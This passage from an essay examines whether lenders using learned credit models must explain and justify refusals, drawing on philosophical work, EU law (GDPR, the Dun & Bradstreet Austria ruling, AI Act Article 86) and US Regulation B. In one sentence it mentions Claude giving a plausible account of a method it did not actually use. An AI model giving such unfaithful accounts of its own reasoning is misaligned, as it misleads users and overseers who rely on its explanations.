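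That argument is somewhat weaker when the same person is refused again and again. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by one company often wrongs nobody, but that the same arbitrary rule can do serious harm when it shuts a person out of a large part of a market. A good borrower refused by one of ten lenders can try the next if each lender makes its own mistakes, but if all ten buy the same score, the other nine will probably refuse the borrower too.

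### Foreseeing, understanding and contesting a decision

In *Smart technologies*, Mireille Hildebrandt argues that people need to be able to anticipate how machines profile them. She describes how companies use such profiles to steer what people buy or how they vote, and treats this as manipulation when the people targeted can't foresee it. A borrower can guess that lenders care about missed payments and behave accordingly, but if a lender also cares about her phone, she can't guess that, so she can't avoid the consequence or prepare an objection.

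In *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, Hildebrandt (2016) also fears that data-driven systems could weaken the procedures through which people challenge governments and companies. She argues that modern law grew up around printed text, which people have to interpret and can therefore dispute. Lawyers argue about what an action means and which rule applies to it, whereas data-driven systems process information about behaviour. For a lawyer, a missed payment might be a broken promise, an honest mistake or the result of a bank's error. The credit model records each of these as a 1 and multiplies it by a weight of 1.0. Hildebrandt's argument is about what institutions are for, and she doesn't measure how often these procedures are weakened.

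A lender might answer that people would cheat if they could foresee the rules. This worry is reasonable for a rule about phones, because applicants could borrow a friend's phone and the correlation would disappear. It is not reasonable for a rule about missed payments, because borrowers who respond by paying on time become better borrowers. A rule that works only while it is secret is therefore a poor justification for a decision, even if it predicts well.

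*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if it is too complicated to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but can't see why its features should matter. For example, the rule "applicants with this phone lose 0.7 points" is easy to follow but makes no sense as a reason. Explanation tools deal only with inscrutability.

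Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document the decisions behind a model, such as the target they chose, the data they used and the alternatives they rejected. Unlike an explanation of the finished model, this record could show that the lender tried the model without phone data and lost almost no accuracy, or that it never tried. Selbst and Barocas don't conclude that lenders should drop every rule that seems strange. Finding patterns that people would have missed is one of the main benefits of machine learning, and a false explanation can seem intuitively right.

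Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) explains why the people affected need explanations themselves. She bases the right on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to an institution and pursue them within it. This requires knowing which rules the institution applies and what is supposed to justify them. Knowing the rules helps a loan applicant decide what to do before she applies again, and knowing their supposed justification helps her hold the lender to account if it treated her unfairly or broke its own rules. An expert audit might protect applicants as a group, but it wouldn't tell her what to correct or argue.

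Others think reliability can be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories that seemed to explain everything have often led to harmful treatments. London argues that careful testing for a specific use can be a better basis for trust than an explanation.

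London is persuasive about treatments, but loans differ in two ways. First, a clinical trial gives a drug to some patients and not to others, so it tests whether the drug helps, while the usual test of a credit model shows only whether it predicts who will default. London warns against treating such associations as causes, and the asthma rule shows that acting on an accurate prediction can be dangerous. Second, doctors and patients both want the patient to recover, but a lender may profit from a rule that treats some applicants badly. Proof that the rule serves the lender's purpose therefore doesn't show that those applicants should accept it.

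### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person consented, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Lenders often buy credit scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, in which the EU's highest court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

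In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what explanation the scoring company must give. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested very good credit, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

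An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to provide other scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the result.

The Court of Justice took a different approach and held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in a form she can easily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain its model however complex it is. The national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

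The word "actually" means that a company can't satisfy the law with a plausible account of a method it didn't use, like the one Claude gave when it described carrying the 1. But most people can't test whether a simple explanation is accurate, and the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which was meant to make such a test possible. A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exception for trade secrets is therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The Austrian court still has to decide the dispute, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

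The ruling would probably allow the company to explain the loan decision this way: "We used your payment history, your other loans and the size of this loan relative to your income. If you had asked for a smaller loan, we would have approved it." The applicant could then check whether the missed payment was a bank's mistake and ask a person to review the case. The Court said the main purpose of the right is to make such challenges possible. But it didn't require the company to show that each factor is a good reason for refusing credit.

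Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, and the decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer made the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

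Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reported that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its original date may still hold. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that the EU also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant refused credit in late 2026 has a safer claim under the GDPR.

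### What US law requires

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a decision, whether a person or a model made it. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, lenders must give specific principal reasons. According to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*, citing internal standards or a failure to reach the required score is not enough.

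The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. But it expressly lets the lender leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

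Lenders also have some choice in how they pick the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These methods can give opposite results. Suppose everyone who just passed had missed a payment, and half of them also had another loan while the other half had a new job. Among all applicants, 20% had missed a payment, 30% had another loan and 25% wanted a large loan for their income. An applicant's gap on a factor is the factor's weight multiplied by the share of the comparison group without that feature.

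| Factor | Weight | Gap from those who just passed | Gap from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Another loan | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Large loan for income | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

When she is compared with applicants who just passed, her main problem is the size of the loan, and the missed payment makes no difference because everyone in that group had one too. When she is compared with all applicants, the missed payment matters most and the size of the loan least. The lender can list all three factors, but with 30, the choice of comparison group matters more, because the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

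The CFPB used to have guidance aimed specifically at learned models. In Circular 2022-03, it warned lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific, accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to tick a reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, explains how lawyers can still use such documents in court.

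The duty remains after the withdrawal. The commentary was still in place in August 2026, including the requirement that lenders using a scoring system disclose the actual reasons. A lender that can't find out why its model produced a refusal still has no exemption. The withdrawal removed the agency's explicit statement that the duty applies to complex algorithms, and perhaps some of the pressure to comply.

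A larger change affects which rules lenders may use. Under Regulation B, a neutral rule could formerly be unlawful if it harmed a protected group disproportionately, which is known as disparate impact. A lender could defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful rule would reasonably meet. This was the closest US credit law came to requiring lenders to justify the rule itself. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB's changes remove this liability from 21 July 2026, and that the agency had already shifted to looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence will often be hard to find for a learned rule, because no person wrote it.

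The change may not last. Fair housing and other groups sued in Washington in May 2026, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The amended regulation was still in force in early November (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*, 2026). The CFPB maintains that the Act never authorised disparate-impact claims. Other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, may still allow some of these claims.

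### What the applicant learns

A US lender could comply by sending the applicant a letter listing "payment history, existing loans, loan amount relative to income". A European lender would have to explain more about how it used her data, and might add that a smaller loan would have been approved. Both answers concern the cause of the refusal, and could help her correct a wrong record, ask for less money or find out that the lender had used something it shouldn't have.

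Neither letter has to include the warrant. She wouldn't learn that 43 of every 100 people with her score repay, how recently the lender tested the model, or whether it is less accurate for self-employed people like her. A lender could add this information at little cost, letting her judge how strong the evidence against her was.

The lender would have to justify the refusal by defending choices that the model can't make. It might defend using the missed payment by arguing that the record reflects something she did, that she could have foreseen the consequence, and that lending at a 57% risk would probably leave her in debt and lose the lender money. She could dispute any of these points, for example by showing that she missed the payment during a hospital stay. If the lender had to defend using the brand of her phone, it could cite only the correlation, and she could dispute only which brand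 she owns.
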